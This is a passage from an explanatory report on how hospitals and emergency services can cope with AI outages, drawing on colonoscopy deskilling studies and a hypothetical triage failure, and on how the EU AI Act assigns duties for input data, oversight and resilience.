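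Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to outages, in which a doctor would have AI one day, lose it the next and expect it back soon. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period, so in this respect their results are better evidence against the Polish finding than the Norwegian results are. Regular use of AI may still make doctors less attentive without it, but the evidence is too mixed to estimate the effect reliably.

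### Local models, drills and planned downtime

A fallback can begin only when someone notices the outage. If a sepsis alert system stops working, the ward gets no alerts, just as it would if no patient had sepsis. The software should therefore show when it last calculated a score, and a separate system should warn staff if that was too long ago, because a warning built into the alert system may stop working too.

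A hospital could also run a backup model on a computer in its own building. Even a model that works only 99% of the time, and so is down for 88 hours a year, would help. If failures are independent, it and the five-part cloud chain would be down at the same time for only about 26 minutes a year. Failures would not be independent if both get their patient data from the same cloud database, or if a power cut in the building takes down both the local computer and the hospital's network. The CrowdStrike fault was on customers' own computers, so a local model on one of them would have stopped too. A backup that nobody uses can go out of date, so the hospital has to update and test it along with the main model.

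Staff can prepare for outages by practising without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend such practice, either in routine work or in simulations. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, to show whether skills are declining. They do not think it is necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less and turn their attention elsewhere, as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI is missing or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń's team said that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

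Practising without AI on real patients may do more harm than good. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies with an adenoma found by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic switched AI off one day in ten, it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. If outages took up 0.1% of working time, and the practice completely prevented the 6-point loss seen in Poland, the clinic would find adenomas during outages in only 0.06 more patients per 1,000 of all those it examined. Practising on simulations avoids the extra missed adenomas. Days without AI would also lead to almost no extra misses where AI brings little benefit, as with the experienced doctors in Norway. Practice could also help doctors spot the AI's mistakes on ordinary days, which may well matter more than outages.

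During planned downtime, a hospital switches the AI off at a quiet time, with extra staff on hand. This tests the whole organisation as well as individual skills. It can reveal that nobody knows who should check the patients instead, or that another program depended on the AI's output. Amazon's outage suggests that such tests are worthwhile, since the company had no procedure for recovering from overloaded server registrations and now plans to test that recovery regularly. The EU's AI Act also mentions backup plans for high-risk systems.

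No trial appears to have compared these three remedies, but they address different problems. A local model is most useful when the decision cannot wait and people cannot do the task fast enough. Drills are more useful for work that people can do unaided, such as examining a patient for sepsis. Planned downtime can show whether either would work in practice, but only for the kind of failure the hospital chooses to test. Amazon's support centre would probably have passed a test in which the account system returned no answer, because its designers had planned for that, so a test would also have needed to include wrong answers from the account system.

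## The EU AI Act's rules on input data and resilience

The European Union's AI Act will require some precautions against bad input and outages. It became law in 2024, but a 2026 amendment postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The Act makes the company that develops a system responsible for the data used to train and test it, and the organisation that uses the system responsible for the input data it controls. The Act sets almost no measurable limits, such as a maximum age for a record. It also does not clearly require anyone to correct a database that many organisations share.

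### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes AI that ranks emergency calls, dispatches ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. It also includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. This applies only if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do.

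The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of "safety component". Software that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that schedules a power station to save fuel would probably not count, but one that keeps the grid from overloading would.

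| Use of AI | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Safety software for electricity, water or road traffic | High-risk (Annex III) |
| Sepsis alerts | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment (Annex I) |
| Driverless cars | Left mostly to EU vehicle law |
| Weather forecasts | Not listed as such |
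| Military targeting | Excluded |

The military exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The targeting process behind the Minab strike would therefore be outside the Act even if a European army had run it. The Act would apply if a civilian ambulance service used the same software to dispatch its crews.

An AI system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on hiring software, the classification depends on how much the system actually influences the decision.

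### What the developer owes

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Four articles set out most of the provider's obligations on data and resilience.

Article 10 covers the data sets used for training, validation (tuning the model and choosing between versions) and testing, but not the data that the system receives in use. These data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which the system will work, so a provider that used only records from large city hospitals might not meet the requirement if the system is meant for a rural hospital. The provider must also check the data sets for gaps, and for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination.

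To find some biases, a developer needs sensitive data. For example, checking whether a triage system underestimates how ill patients with dark skin are, perhaps because of pulse oximeter readings, requires knowing which patients have dark skin. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions, and the amendment extended this permission to deployers, for whom checking for bias remains voluntary. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

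Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use. These must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice anomalies, disregard the output and stop the system safely. It also requires that the system enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. But it does not set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that people must catch, or a minimum time in which to catch them.

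Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from other systems around it. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require them to do so.

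### What the user owes

The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires itself and bases its output on, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. Under *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, deployers must ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that they control it.

This requirement is weaker than the one for training data because it does not mention errors or completeness. Neither article explicitly requires data to be current. A court might decide that an outdated record is not relevant, but the text leaves this unclear. "Representative" describes a collection of records, so it is also an odd standard for a single decision based on one patient's file.

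Deployers have other duties whether or not they control the input data. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

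A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could affect hospitals that retrain a model on their own patients' data, as they can with the revised Epic sepsis model, unless the original provider planned for the retraining in its assessment. Under the amendment, the original provider must tell the new one about the system's known limitations and failure modes.

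### A hospital that loses its network

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to triage emergency patients. The system combines vital signs with medical records from a regional database, and the hospital keeps a local copy of the records that normally updates every few minutes. At 9 a.m. the network link to the database fails. The system keeps using the local copy and gives no warning.

At 10 a.m. a clinic prescribes a blood thinner to a 70-year-old man, who takes the first tablet immediately. At 8 p.m. he falls, hits his head and arrives at the hospital too dazed to mention the drug. A blood thinner makes bleeding in the brain more likely, so he should see a doctor within ten minutes. But the local copy is eleven hours old and does not list the drug, so the system gives him a one-hour wait.

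If all the duties already applied, the provider and the hospital should have done the following.

| Party | What it should have done | Article | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tested the system on data that resembles the hospital's patients and records | 10 | How representative is sufficient |
| Provider | Told the hospital how current the records must be | 13 | When such a specification is "appropriate" |
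| Provider | Enabled the nurse to notice the fault and override the ranking | 14 | How often and how fast people must catch errors |
| Provider | Prepared the system for a lost connection | 15 | How much resilience is "possible" |
| Hospital | Kept its local copy relevant and representative | 26(4) | How old a record may be |
| Hospital | Monitored the system, and suspended it on seeing a risk | 26(5) | How soon it must notice |
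| Hospital | Kept the logs it controls | 26(6) | How long beyond six months |

The only number in the table is the six-month period for keeping logs, which help investigators after the event but do not help the patient. California's rules for driverless cars, by contrast, require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

Suppose that 200 patients arrive during the outage and the local copy of their records lacks an important change for two of them. Because the Act gives no numbers, the hospital could argue that a copy that is right for 99% of patients is sufficiently representative, even though the system ranked those two using dangerously outdated records.

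Who is at fault would depend largely on the instructions. If they told the hospital not to use records more than an hour old, the hospital broke them from 10 a.m. onwards. If they did not mention the age of records, the provider is more likely to be at fault, because a network failure is easy to foresee. A good design would have shown the nurse the age of the record, or ranked patients by vital signs alone and made this clear on screen. Software can easily do either, because a stopped update is easier to detect than a false record that looks normal.

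Article 26 does not require a drill or a backup, so a hospital could meet its duty to suspend the system and still have too few nurses to triage patients without it.

### Who answers for a shared database

Even when the network works, the triage system can receive wrong data from the regional database, for example because a clinic never entered a prescription. One objection to the Act is that it leaves nobody responsible for such an error. The provider is responsible for development data and the hospital for the input data it controls, but neither controls the database. The agency that runs the database is neither a provider nor a deployer of the triage system.

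The Act's rule for suppliers does not clearly close this gap. Under Article 25(4), a provider needs a written agreement with any company that supplies it with AI models, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system, and the amendment made breaches of this rule subject to fines. The list of supplies does not include data, though the database might count as a service. Even then, the rule would probably not apply if the hospital, rather than the provider, arranged the connection.

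Information may also not pass between the parties. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue that when hiring software is built on another company's language model, the software's provider may not get the technical information it needs to show compliance, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. A hospital that does not know how a regional agency updates its records has a similar problem.

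The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires whoever is responsible for personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The agency or the clinic would therefore normally have to correct the man's record, though the GDPR sets no time limit in hours for this either. It also requires security measures suited to the risk, which can include the ability to restore access to the data promptly after a technical failure. It does not cover data that isn't about people, such as a register of buildings or a map of gas pipes.

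The provider and the hospital are still responsible for using a shared database safely, although the objection is right that the AI Act makes nobody responsible for correcting it. Article 15 covers faults that come from other systems, and the hospital's duties to monitor the AI system and suspend its use apply regardless of who controls the data.

Making someone responsible for updating the data would not be enough either. Each entry in the US target database had an agency responsible for updating it, but the Minab school was still listed as part of a naval base. A contract between the hospital and the regional agency could do more by setting a maximum delay for new prescriptions, requiring an alert when updates stop and naming the person who receives it. The Act permits such a contract but does not require one.

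### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III uses, such as triage and emergency calls, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A triage system can be both an Annex III use and a medical device. Its provider then follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, but the amended timetable gives no separate date for such systems. December 2027 is the safer assumption, because the system is on the Annex III list either way. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements, so the duties for medical devices may still change.

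Many older systems will stay outside the rules. A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private hospital could use an old system indefinitely. This could discourage improvements, since a provider might hesitate to add a warning about old records, for example, if the change could bring the whole system under the Act.

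### How far the standards have come

Technical standards could supply the tests and limits that the Act leaves out. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act*. As of the timeline's October 2026 update, only one standard had been cited, and the rest were still in development.

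That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Providers still have no such standard for the articles on data, instructions, oversight or robustness.

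CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the standards bodies save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation before it goes well. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version, so the first version could contain faults that someone has already pointed out. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

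### Whether the delay is justified

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justified the delay mainly by the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. They argued that keeping the original date could significantly raise the cost of compliance. This concern is reasonable because, without a standard, the provider of the triage system would have to guess what "as resilient as possible" means and might pay for tests that an authority later rejects, which small companies could least afford.

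The case against the delay is that hospitals and emergency services already use AI, and that systems reaching the market during the extra 16 months may stay outside the rules permanently. If providers launch ten new models of triage system a year, about 13 more can qualify for the exemption.

Several of the duties also don't need a technical standard. A provider can state how current the input must be, and a hospital can keep logs and suspend a system that seems dangerous. Lawmakers could have let these duties start on time and postponed only those that depend on tests of accuracy and robustness. Splitting the duties would have been awkward, because a hospital relies on the provider's instructions to know what to monitor, but it would have given people some protection sooner. The delay probably matters less for hospitals, where medical device and data protection law already apply, than for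 software that ranks emergency calls.

The delay may not achieve its purpose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension. If the standards bodies miss their deadlines again, providers will face the same uncertainty in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026.
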